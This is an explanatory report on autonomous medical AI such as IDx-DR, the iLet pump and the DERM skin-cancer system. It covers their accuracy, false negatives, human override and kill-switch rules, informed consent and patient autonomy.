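# Patient autonomy, consent and human override when AI diagnoses or treats without a clinician's review

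## What does it mean for AI to diagnose or treat without a clinician's review?

Autonomous medical AI is software that diagnoses or treats a patient without a clinician checking the individual decision before it takes effect. Much other medical software leaves that decision to a person. For example, a program marks a suspicious spot on a scan, and a radiologist looks at the spot and writes the report. Using autonomous systems raises questions about what patients are agreeing to, how they can refuse or stop the machine, and whether the law should require a human who can overrule it.

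In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A member of staff in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye care professional or rescreening in 12 months, according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). Previously, an eye specialist made that decision by examining the patient or reading photographs sent by the office. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. With IDx-DR, patients get a result at the doctor's office without a second appointment.

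The iLet Bionic Pancreas treats people aged six and older with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make no insulin, and nobody approves its doses. It combines an insulin pump, a glucose sensor and dosing software. With a conventional pump, patients and clinicians adjust the settings by hand, and the patient counts the carbohydrate in each meal. The iLet needs only the user's body weight to start. After that, as the FDA explained when it cleared the device, the software determines the background insulin, the corrections when glucose runs high and the doses for meals, which the user describes only as small, medium or large.

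### The American Medical Association's three classes

American medicine has a standard vocabulary, drawn from billing, for how much of the work a machine does. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes doctors use to report their services for payment. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three classes by what it produces and what part that output plays in care. Only one code for AI existed in 2021. By mid-2026 the CPT Editorial Panel had accepted 43, some of them for insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel sharpened the definitions in May 2026 because applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the classes apart.

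Assistive software shows a doctor clinically relevant data without scoring it, and the doctor must interpret it. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score or an index, but doesn't reach a conclusion. The 2025 edition of the AMA's *Appendix S* gives the example of a program that estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries without an invasive test. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion with no doctor involved at the time. The 2025 edition's example is retinal imaging, which is what IDx-DR does.

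The AMA divides the autonomous class into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must decide whether to carry it out. At Level II, the software can act, but it must first leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action, for instance by sounding an alert. At Level III, the software acts and continues unless a clinician steps in. The AMA still expects clinicians to oversee Level III software, but typically by reviewing many past interventions to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals.

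The AMA's word "autonomous" covers some software that can change nothing until a doctor agrees. A narrower sense matters more for patients, in which an autonomous system's diagnosis or treatment takes effect without a clinician reviewing that individual decision. IDx-DR shows how the two senses differ. The physician sees its result but makes no independent reading of the images, even though the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, describes something that sounds like Level I: physicians are to review the result and advise the patient about referral. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that primary care doctors may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina themselves, which is the reason for having the software. A doctor in that position can set the result aside but has little ground for doing so. A specialist examines the eye after a positive result, but quite possibly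 no expert looks at it for a year after a negative one.

### Loops, overrides and off switches

Engineers make similar distinctions based on the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody reviews individual decisions unless the system refers a case to a clinician under set rules, which is called escalation.

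*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to hospitals and defines "on the loop" more loosely than the definition above. Staff may review flagged or sampled actions shortly after the event, with nobody watching at the time. That may be good enough for a routine phone call to a patient, but it is much less useful for a drug the patient has already swallowed. The paper proposes judging this oversight by whether staff find errors in time to correct them.

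The same system can move from one arrangement to another. In Utah, an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions under a regulatory sandbox, in which a state suspends certain rules for a limited, monitored trial. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the program covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. According to Healthesystems, physicians review these prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy, and review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Under that plan, the physician moves from in the loop to on the loop at patient 251, while the software's task stays the same.

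Requiring human review doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is known as automation bias. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when clinicians barely edit an AI's draft, the draft may have been accurate or the clinicians may not have checked it carefully. They also cite a study of hospital quality records in which human reviewers were wrong in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI.

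This vocabulary has a larger gap, at least for anyone interested in patients. Poursoltan and colleagues explicitly use "human" to mean health system staff and exclude patients. The AMA's three levels likewise give the power to reject, cancel or intervene to a physician or other qualified professional. A hospital could therefore technically have a human on the loop while the patient controls nothing. Conversely, a person wearing an insulin pump at home can take it off overnight, even though no clinician is watching it.

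An override replaces one of the system's decisions with a human decision while the system keeps running, as when a doctor refers a patient to whom IDx-DR gave a negative result. A kill switch stops the system from acting, for one patient or for all of them. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires both for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

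Different people can hold these powers. A patient may be able to stop their own treatment, a clinician to overrule a decision, and a maker or regulator to withdraw the system from everyone. Debates about "human control" often fail to distinguish the three, although a device can allow any one without the others.

The European text adds that the system must come to a halt in a safe state, meaning the least harmful condition for a device to fall back to when someone stops it or it fails. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes a similar "fallback mode" that a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. A safe state is easy to find for a diagnostic system. If IDx-DR gives no result, the instructions on its label are to retest the patient or refer them to an eye specialist. It is harder to find one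 for a device that treats patients. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin will become dangerously ill, and a patient on a ventilator needs the next breath. Switching these devices off may do the most harm, so someone has to decide in advance what they will do instead.

### A single decision and continuous action

IDx-DR makes one decision, while the iLet works in a closed loop, repeatedly measuring the body, computing a response and delivering it. The FDA's 2023 guidance lists other closed-loop devices, including anaesthesia machines that adjust the drug according to the patient's brain activity, ventilators that change the oxygen supply as blood oxygen rises or falls, and pumps that control blood pressure.

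The difference matters for consent because a single decision leaves the patient time to respond before anything happens to them. Someone whom IDx-DR flags can ask questions, get a second opinion or skip the appointment. A closed loop doesn't leave that time. It doses even while the patient is asleep, and a pump that woke them to ask permission would be of little use. The patient therefore has to give standing consent, which means they agree once and that agreement is taken to cover many later decisions by the system. It is hard to say how much one agreement can cover, because the patient couldn't have foreseen each dose when they agreed.

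Errors also differ in how they can be corrected. A wrong scan result stays wrong until somebody checks it, while a closed loop can often correct its own mistake because the next measurement shows that the last dose was too small. If the sensor is faulty, though, the same feedback can produce one wrong dose after another. A person then needs to notice and take over, but the FDA warns that automation can make people less able to do so. Users who interact less with a device may lose track of what it is doing, and clinical skills fade when the machine always does the work.

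### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

People use "AI" for at least three sorts of program, and they differ in how well anyone can predict what the program will do.

A program with fixed rules follows instructions that engineers wrote. An implantable defibrillator, for example, compares the heartbeat with criteria that a clinician can inspect and adjust, so the clinician can tell the patient roughly what will set off a shock.

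A trained model gets its rules from examples. IDx-DR contains detectors for the marks that diabetes leaves on the retina, most of them neural networks, and another trained program combines their outputs into one result. Nobody can state the rule it applies to a given eye, but its error rate can be measured. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the complete system was locked before their trial began, so the trial's figures apply to a fixed version of the software. The iLet is an in-between case. The FDA calls its algorithm adaptive because it keeps adjusting to the wearer's insulin needs.

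Language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate new text in reply to whatever a user types. The same question can draw different answers depending on wording and context, as the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains. The underlying model often belongs to another company, which may update it after the medical product is on sale, so earlier error rates may not apply to the current version. American regulators have little experience with medical products that use these models. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign that any of them used generative AI, which includes language models. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might assess such products, but the paper sets no rules. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input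 For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scale that runs from software that only informs, such as a risk score, to software that prescribes on its own.

### The elements of informed consent

Informed consent is permission given by a capable person who has been told what matters to the choice and is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how the doctrine became dominant in clinical practice during the twentieth century, displacing an older ethos of trusting that the doctor knows best. Its five elements are the capacity to understand and decide, disclosure of the relevant facts, understanding of those facts, a voluntary choice, and permission. The scheme of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, given in *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article on the term's meaning and elements, has seven because it includes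 the recommendation of a plan and splits permission into a decision and an authorisation. Autonomous systems strain several of these elements. A patient may lose capacity at the moment a device acts, as when a dangerous heart rhythm causes a faint. A patient is hardly free to refuse the machine if the only alternative is a wait of several months. It is also hard to say what adequate disclosure about a language model would contain.

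### The main systems

| System | What it decides | Who sees the decision | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) | Whether a person with diabetes needs an eye specialist | The primary care clinician and the patient, as a finished result | The patient, by declining the scan; the clinician can refer regardless |
| Automated insulin systems such as the iLet | How much insulin to give, around the clock | The user, on the device; the clinic, later, in the records | The user |
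| Implantable defibrillators | Whether a heart rhythm calls for a shock | Nobody beforehand; the clinic, later, in the device's log | Normally a clinician |
| Adaptive brain stimulators | How strongly to stimulate as brain signals change | The clinic, in recorded data | The clinician; often the patient too, with a handheld control |
| Doctronic, in Utah | Whether to renew an existing prescription | The pharmacist; a physician, before or after the event depending on the phase | The pharmacist, by escalating to a physician; the state, for everyone |
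| Therapy chatbots | What to say next to a person seeking help | Usually only the user | The user, by leaving; the maker, for everyone |

Some of these are not AI in the current sense. Defibrillators run fixed algorithms, but the table includes them because the rules on stopping them are the oldest.

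## How do diagnostic systems work when no clinician reads the result?

If a diagnostic system working alone raises a false alarm, a doctor will usually discover the mistake at the follow-up appointment, but if it clears someone who has the disease, quite possibly nobody will look again. The harm from such a false negative depends largely on what happens to the patient next. People who test negative on the American eye test IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, are due back in a year, while people cleared by the skin cancer system DERM can lose their place in the queue for a specialist in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

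### IDx-DR, from photograph to result

The camera operator needs no background in eye care. For the trial that led to the system's authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues recruited existing staff at primary care offices who had never photographed an eye, and gave them four hours of training. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

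One program checks the four photographs before another looks for disease. It tests focus, colour and exposure, and whether the pictures show the right part of the retina. This takes seconds, so the operator can retake the pictures while the patient is still in the chair. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient drops that widen the pupils, then tries up to three more times. The system accepted the first attempt for about 65% of the trial's participants, and 24% needed the drops. For 33 of 852 people, it never accepted the pictures. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a failed test does not rule it out.

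If the pictures pass, the software reports whether it detected "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy. The cut-off follows American ophthalmology guidance, under which people with no retinopathy or a mild form need only a yearly check. A patient can therefore get a negative result despite already having some retinal damage. LumineticsCore sends the result straight to the patient's electronic health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. A patient with a positive result then has to make and keep an appointment with an eye specialist.

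### The trial behind the authorisation

Between January and July 2017, 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy enrolled at ten primary care sites. After the IDx-DR test, certified photographers took pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the test did, and each participant also had a scan that measures swelling. Experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results. The company, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor held the software and the data so that IDx could not access either.

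IDx-DR and the readers both produced results for 819 people. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom a test flags) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The readers did not completely grade another 40 people. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been about 81%.

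Most of the 25 cases that IDx-DR missed, out of 198, were probably not the most serious ones. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and IDx-DR missed one of them. It detected all 16 people with the most advanced form. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a specialist's examination is a less reliable safeguard than patients might assume.

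The software looks only for damage from diabetes. It returned negative results for six people with enlarged optic cups, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and for 13 with changes that sometimes indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues did not design the trial to measure such misses, but a patient told "negative" might easily assume their eyes are healthy.

### Evidence since 2018

The 2017 trial measured accuracy but could not show whether more people would get their eyes examined, which was the main argument for the device. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, ACCESS, that tested this. Young people with diabetes either had an autonomous eye exam during a clinic visit, with a result in about ten minutes, or got the usual advice to see an eye doctor.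 *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* gives the completion rate in the AI group as 100%, and the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* gives the rate in the usual-care group as 22%. In the workshop report, Wolf also described screening rates in a paediatric setting rising from 49% to 95%.

The gap is very large, in large part because one group had the test on the spot while the other had to arrange a separate appointment. The device is designed to provide that convenience. But ACCESS did not measure whether anyone kept their sight, and its author affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore.

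An eye test protects sight only if people who test positive see a specialist, and many don't. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes an American cohort in which IDx-DR assisted human graders, and 99 of 279 patients in the AI group attended follow-up within three months, compared with 14 of 117 in the comparison group. The fast result helped in both places, but about half the patients in Rwanda who received one still didn't see the specialist who was supposed to check it.

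The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. A newer version, LumineticsGo, works with a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that this version takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina than the original.

### DERM and the urgent skin cancer referral

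DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, is used later in a patient's care, after a GP has found a mole or patch of skin suspicious enough for an urgent referral. According to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022), the patient then goes to an imaging clinic, where staff take consent and a medical history. They photograph the lesion with a smartphone fitted with a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin.

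The DERM software assigns the lesion to one of seven categories: three cancers, three conditions that may precede cancer or resemble it, and "benign". If a lesion has features of more than one category, DERM picks the more serious. An NHS dermatologist reviews the pictures of anything it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. If the label is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway and send the result with advice on what to watch for. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, describes this process in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). DERM can't assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway, including those under hair or on the palms and soles.

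In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that all 18 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) in South East England would start using DERM. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 English trusts already had it and that the expansion covers another 9 million people. According to the company's own monitoring, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, according to NICE, only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so a program that called every lesion benign would be right 94% of the time.

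### The cancers DERM missed

The most detailed independent evidence comes from a hospital trust in Greater Manchester. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there, from November 2024. The trust did not let the software discharge anyone alone, so dermatologists checked every planned discharge. They reviewed 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They sent 80 of these patients for an in-person appointment, and 35 had biopsies. Four patients whose lesions DERM had classified as benign had cancer. Three had basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one had a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread.

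Four cases are too few to show that the company's error rate is wrong. The software may also have missed other cases, because the reviewers discharged the remaining 231 patients and the study would not include any cancer that they overlooked too. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

They also found three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labelled as actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. Those patients saw a dermatologist because this trust refers such lesions. According to Skin Analytics' 2022 account, hospitals "often but not always" refer them. Whether the same output leads to an appointment can therefore depend on a local setting.

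Evidence from the company's side is more favourable. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that no patient discharged after a DERM assessment had come back with cancer in the same lesion. However, this method finds a missed cancer only if the patient returns and somebody diagnoses it. In a study of a related product, DERM+, doctors had already chosen every lesion for biopsy, so the true diagnosis was known. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) gives DERM+'s sensitivity as 93.7% for melanoma, which means it missed eight of 126, and 100% for squamous cell carcinoma.

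The largest report on autonomous use came from a European dermatology congress in autumn 2026. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes 8,391 patients assessed with the device at two hospital sites. The device has Class III certification, the highest European risk class, which Skin Analytics says no other autonomous skin system holds. The sites discharged 31% and 25% of patients without a clinician's review. The researchers called false negatives rare and found no harm within the follow-up available, though a slow-growing cancer could take longer than that to be detected.

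### NICE's position and the second human check

NICE's committee at first wanted only more research, but in May 2025 it recommended DERM conditionally for three years while the company, Skin Analytics, collects evidence. The software may work alone, but services must monitor its accuracy, and a health professional must review the pictures of anyone with black or brown skin. In one of the main studies 1% of participants had black skin, and in another nobody did. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says its platform automatically sends cases involving black or brown skin to a clinician, and that they make up about 2–4% of patients.

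For everyone else, the second check is largely a local choice. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider a second human reading when they first introduce DERM, then move to autonomous use once they are confident in its performance. A dermatologist may therefore check benign results in one town but not in the next.

NICE last reviewed the guidance on 17 March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, but it revised the evidence it wants. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* had listed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs as essential for its next decision. The March update reclassified this comparison as helpful but not essential. NICE regards the existing evidence on it as good but indirect. NICE still considers evidence on DERM's effect on hospital workload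 and its accuracy in black and brown skin essential, and now asks for data from both autonomous and human-reviewed use.

### Referral errors and discharge errors

Both systems send positive results to a clinician, who can catch false positives if the patient attends. By default, no clinician checks negative results. The systems differ in the care the patient would otherwise have had. Someone who takes the IDx-DR test at a routine visit has no symptoms and might well have skipped the eye exam. After a false negative, they are often no worse off than before, except for the false reassurance, and they are due another test in a year. Someone on the urgent skin pathway was already going to see a specialist. After a false negative from DERM, they no longer see that specialist, and they are not tested again unless they ask.

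Suppose 10,000 people with urgent referrals have a DERM assessment. At NICE's figure of 6%, 600 of them have skin cancer. The company data that NICE examined put DERM's sensitivity at 97%, so it flags 582 of them and wrongly gives the other 18 a benign result. The company's economic model used a specificity of 42%, based on results in practice, so 3,948 of the 9,400 people without cancer also get a benign result. About one benign result in 220 is therefore wrong. The table shows the same calculation for IDx-DR, using the rates from its trial.

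| Per 10,000 people tested | IDx-DR | DERM |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 2,380 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,075 | 582 |
| Wrongly reassured | 305 | 18 |
| Flagged without having the disease | 709 | 5,452 |
| Negative results that are wrong | About 1 in 24 | About 1 in 220 |
| Next scheduled check after a negative result | In 12 months | None |

IDx-DR wrongly reassures far more people than DERM, partly because the disease is much more common among those it tests. Its trial also recruited extra patients at high risk, so an ordinary clinic would see fewer misses. Most of the 305 people it misses would have disease that doesn't yet threaten their sight. The 18 people DERM misses have cancer and no further appointment. One study in routine care estimated DERM's sensitivity at 94%, which would double its misses to 36.

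Dermatologists miss cancers too. In that study, dermatologists reading photographs had a sensitivity of 97%. In another, dermatologists examining patients in person found 93.8% of cancers and DERM found 96%. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped in both studies, and neither formally tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. NICE's committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. The reason to worry about discharge is therefore that the software's mistakes have fewer chances of being caught, not that it is worse than a doctor.

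ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, applies the discharge design to chest X-rays. It issues a report by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves all other images to a radiologist. If it makes the more dangerous error of reporting an abnormal X-ray as normal, no radiologist sees the mistake. Oxipit also sells software, described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, that compares radiologists' finished reports with the images and looks for findings they missed.

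Skin Analytics (2026) is also moving DERM to an earlier point in care. In June 2026 it announced DERM Zero, which runs on an ordinary smartphone without a dermoscope. Pharmacies could use it without a second review. A false negative at that stage could stop someone from seeing a GP. NICE's guidance doesn't cover use before referral.

### What can a patient do about a false negative?

A patient can't tell a false negative from a true one because both results look the same. The practical protection is another examination, and the two systems differ in how easy it is to get one.

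Patients screened with IDx-DR mainly have to come back the following year. Those who develop blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight shouldn't wait that long, whatever their last result was. The 2017 trial excluded people with these symptoms, so its accuracy figures don't apply to them.

After a DERM discharge, patients have to watch the lesion themselves. NHS England says they should seek further advice if it keeps changing or worries them, and a GP can then refer them again. This works best when the cancer changes visibly, is somewhere the patient can see, and the patient hasn't taken the first result as final. Lay members of NICE's committee feared that people would distrust a benign result from AI alone and go back to their GP. That would take up NHS appointments, but a little distrust is useful because missed cancers are found when patients return.

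Patients have more control before the test. NHS England recommends that hospitals get patients' informed consent before DERM analyses their pictures, and in the study reported at the European congress 86% of patients agreed to an autonomous decision. Whether patients who refuse can insist on a human reading is a separate question. Refusing may also mean a longer wait, and a dermatologist can miss the cancer too. NICE's experts wanted patients to know the waiting times and how the AI's accuracy compares with the alternatives. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports a study of more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members of the public in which avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group. The chance that a benign result is wrong would therefore be more useful to them than the number of cancers the system has found.

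Hospitals can look for mistakes that individual patients cannot notice. They could check whether people they discharged were later diagnosed with cancer, and NICE names the national cancer registry as a possible data source. These checks would come too late to speed up those patients' diagnoses, but they would give later patients a more reliable error rate.

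## Can patients govern their own care when a machine decides the treatment?

Patients can govern their own care without making every decision in it. Someone who agrees to an operation leaves many small choices to the surgeon, and few people would call that a loss of control. Patients might also keep control when a machine decides the treatment, depending on who chose the machine's goal and whether they can find out what it did and withdraw. These conditions may matter more than whether a clinician reviews each decision.

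### What patient autonomy requires

The standard account of autonomy in medical ethics comes from Beauchamp and Childress, who assess choices one at a time. Walker (2014), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, explains that they count a choice as autonomous when a normal chooser makes it intentionally, with understanding, and free of influences that determine what the chooser does. Those influences can be external, such as a relative's threat, or internal, such as a compulsion.

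If we judge autonomy by single choices, the only choice to assess with an insulin pump is the wearer's standing consent. Walker thinks this focus is a mistake and argues that medical ethics should respect the autonomous person instead.

Some philosophers judge autonomy by a person's deeper commitments. A smoker who longs to quit may light a cigarette intentionally and fully aware of the risks, yet the act goes against what they care about. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe an autonomous life as one in which people realise their authentic preferences because they chose what to do with those preferences in mind. A device that works while its wearer sleeps could support autonomy in this sense if the wearer chose it for what it would do for them.

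A treatment can match a patient's preferences even when the patient didn't choose it. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years and announces which treatment is best. The doctor is right, and the patient has good reason to believe it, but the doctor has still taken over a decision that belonged to the patient. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) makes a related point about software that predicts what a patient who has lost capacity would have wanted. Even a perfect prediction would satisfy the patient's wishes without the patient having decided anything.

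On relational accounts of autonomy, a person can depend on others and still be autonomous. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) draws on a "scaffolded" model, in which people need information and support from others to make autonomous decisions. On this model, relying on a machine threatens autonomy no more than relying on a nurse's explanation does. But the clinician whom the machine replaces often provided some of that support, and a patient who gets a result from a camera operator may have nobody to discuss it with.

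### Whose goal does the machine pursue?

A program that ranks treatments has to weigh a longer life against side effects, using priorities that somebody chose. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised this problem about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that sorted cancer treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those it did not recommend. If such value judgements are fixed and hidden, McDougall argues, medicine risks returning to paternalism, with the computer taking the doctor's old role. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which responds to each patient's treatment goals.

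The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disputed this argument, and *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) later revisited the exchange. One objection was that the argument confused advice with decisions. Watson only advised, so an oncologist who knew that a patient dreaded nausea could reject a recommended drug that caused it. That is a reasonable defence of Watson, but it doesn't apply to an autonomous system, whose decision takes effect before anyone can notice that it conflicts with the patient's preferences.

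Doctors' recommendations can also serve goals that patients don't know about, because doctors often rely on trials that measured survival or tumour size. But a patient can tell a doctor that they care about something else, while many devices give patients no way to enter that preference.

### Two patients with the same cancer

Muralidharan and colleagues describe two patients, Hal and Sal, who are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them another six months but cause great suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and is not waiting for any event. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy would therefore benefit Sal but not Hal.

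Suppose a program chose a cancer patient's treatment solely to maximize quality-adjusted time, which is the length of the patient's life multiplied by a score for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than death. If each week of palliative care, which treats symptoms rather than the cancer, had an invented score of 0.5, three weeks would count as 1.5 quality-adjusted weeks. Chemotherapy offers about 29 weeks, but its total depends on how heavily the program's designers count the suffering.

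| Score for a week on chemotherapy | Total for palliative care | Total for chemotherapy | Program's choice for both | Who gets the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 5.8 | Chemotherapy | Hal |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.45 | Palliative care | Sal |

The program gives the same answer to two patients with the same medical data, even if they want different things from treatment, so it fails one of them whichever score the designers pick. More accurate predictions about the cancer wouldn't help. Insulin pumps have a milder version of this problem, since two wearers may disagree about how much risk of dangerously low blood sugar they would accept for a lower average.

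The program could ask patients what they value. Hal could tell it that weeks of severe suffering are worth less than nothing to him, and Sal that she values being alive in week 26 enormously. The program would then choose differently for each. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that this flexibility is important but doubt that it is enough. Designers can't anticipate every event a patient might be living for, and preferences come with conditions. Sal wants chemotherapy only if it will get her to the birth. If the program predicts that it will add four months, she no longer has a reason to have it, but she can't tell that if the program's whole answer is "chemotherapy".

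They conclude that Sal needs an explanation of how the treatment serves what she cares about. Publishing the program's inner workings wouldn't provide one. Telling her what its designers trained it to maximise wouldn't either, because she still wouldn't know what outcome the program predicts for her. A doctor who understood the recommendation could give her the explanation in a sentence or two.

### Unanswered questions and default choices

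Patients may have nobody to ask about an autonomous system's decision. The primary care doctor who passes on an IDx-DR result usually can't interpret the retinal photographs, so can't usefully explain why the
system found signs of eye damage. An automated insulin pump has already given the dose by the time its wearer thinks to question it.

Defaults also influence patients' choices. *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, by Kiener and Douglas, compares brain implants with nudges, which arrange a choice so that people tend to take one option. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension unless they decline. Defenders of nudging generally want people to be able to notice the nudge and avoid it easily. By that standard, a benign result from DERM is a strong default, because a patient who does nothing stays discharged and needs a new referral to see a dermatologist.

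*Ethical challenges to patient autonomy in the era of artificial intelligence* (Mohammadnejad, Raiesifar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2010 to mid-2025 and found a wider range of concerns. Patients who rely on AI for a long time may become less able to think decisions through. The order and framing of options can push patients towards one without their noticing. Older and poorer people, and those with little digital experience, may find it harder to take part in decisions that involve AI, and software designed for individual decisions can suit families that decide together poorly. The review also found that AI can strengthen autonomy by giving people better information. Only 14 studies met its criteria, and it covers AI in health care generally, including software that only advises, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as a measure of how often patients lose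 control.

### The case for delegating

Taking a decision away from a doctor doesn't in itself reduce the patient's autonomy. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that doctors are free to use their judgement because it helps patients, so that freedom could justifiably shrink if something else helped patients more. Patients' freedom to make their own choices, even unwise ones, needs no such justification. The paper nevertheless concludes that doctors need their discretion given the limits of current AI tools, partly because general rules don't fit every patient. Hal and Sal's case has the same problem.

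A device can also free people from decisions they never wanted to make. A person with diabetes may well prefer not to think about carbohydrates at dinner. Kiener and Douglas describe a hypothetical patient, Maria, a journalist whose weekly seizures make it dangerous for her to live alone. An implant that detects and prevents seizures reduces them to one or two a year. Maria can block any intervention through an app, but most of the benefit to her comes from being able to plan activities safely.

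Maya, another of their invented patients, wants less involvement because she finds the warnings of coming seizures nearly as disabling as the seizures. After discussing it with her medical team, she switches the implant to a "stealth mode" in which it acts without telling her. She gives up the information and the chance to refuse each intervention, but it is hard to see this as a loss of autonomy, since she understood what she was giving up and had her own reasons for doing so. More control can also harm a patient. Daniel, who can adjust the same implant himself, finds a setting that makes him calm and keeps turning it up until seeking calm takes over his life.

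Care without an appointment can also widen choice. A test on the spot, like the eye exam in the ACCESS trial, may be the first realistic option for people who can't easily take another day off work or school. But it adds to their choices only if the clinic still offers referrals to those who prefer a human.

### Three conditions for delegation

Patients who delegate treatment decisions to a machine remain in charge if they set or accept its goal, can learn what it did, and can take the decisions back. If any one of these conditions is missing, the arrangement starts to look like a loss of control, even when the treatment works.

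Accepting a goal requires knowing what it is. Most patients would accept "find cancer if it is there" as DERM's goal, and they can make that goal their own without having designed the software. But Hal wouldn't accept the cancer program's target if he understood it, and a consent form that mentioned only "AI-assisted treatment selection" would give him no chance to object. This condition is harder to meet for treatment than for diagnosis because treatments involve more trade-offs.

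Kiener and Douglas distinguish knowing that an implant is in place and what it is for ("type transparency") from knowing about each time it acts ("token transparency"). They would put the general knowledge first and add reports of individual actions only where these help the particular patient. Maya meets this standard, but a patient who never learned that software had discharged them would not, even if the result was correct, because they wouldn't know there was a decision to question. This standard is separate from what the law requires clinics to disclose.

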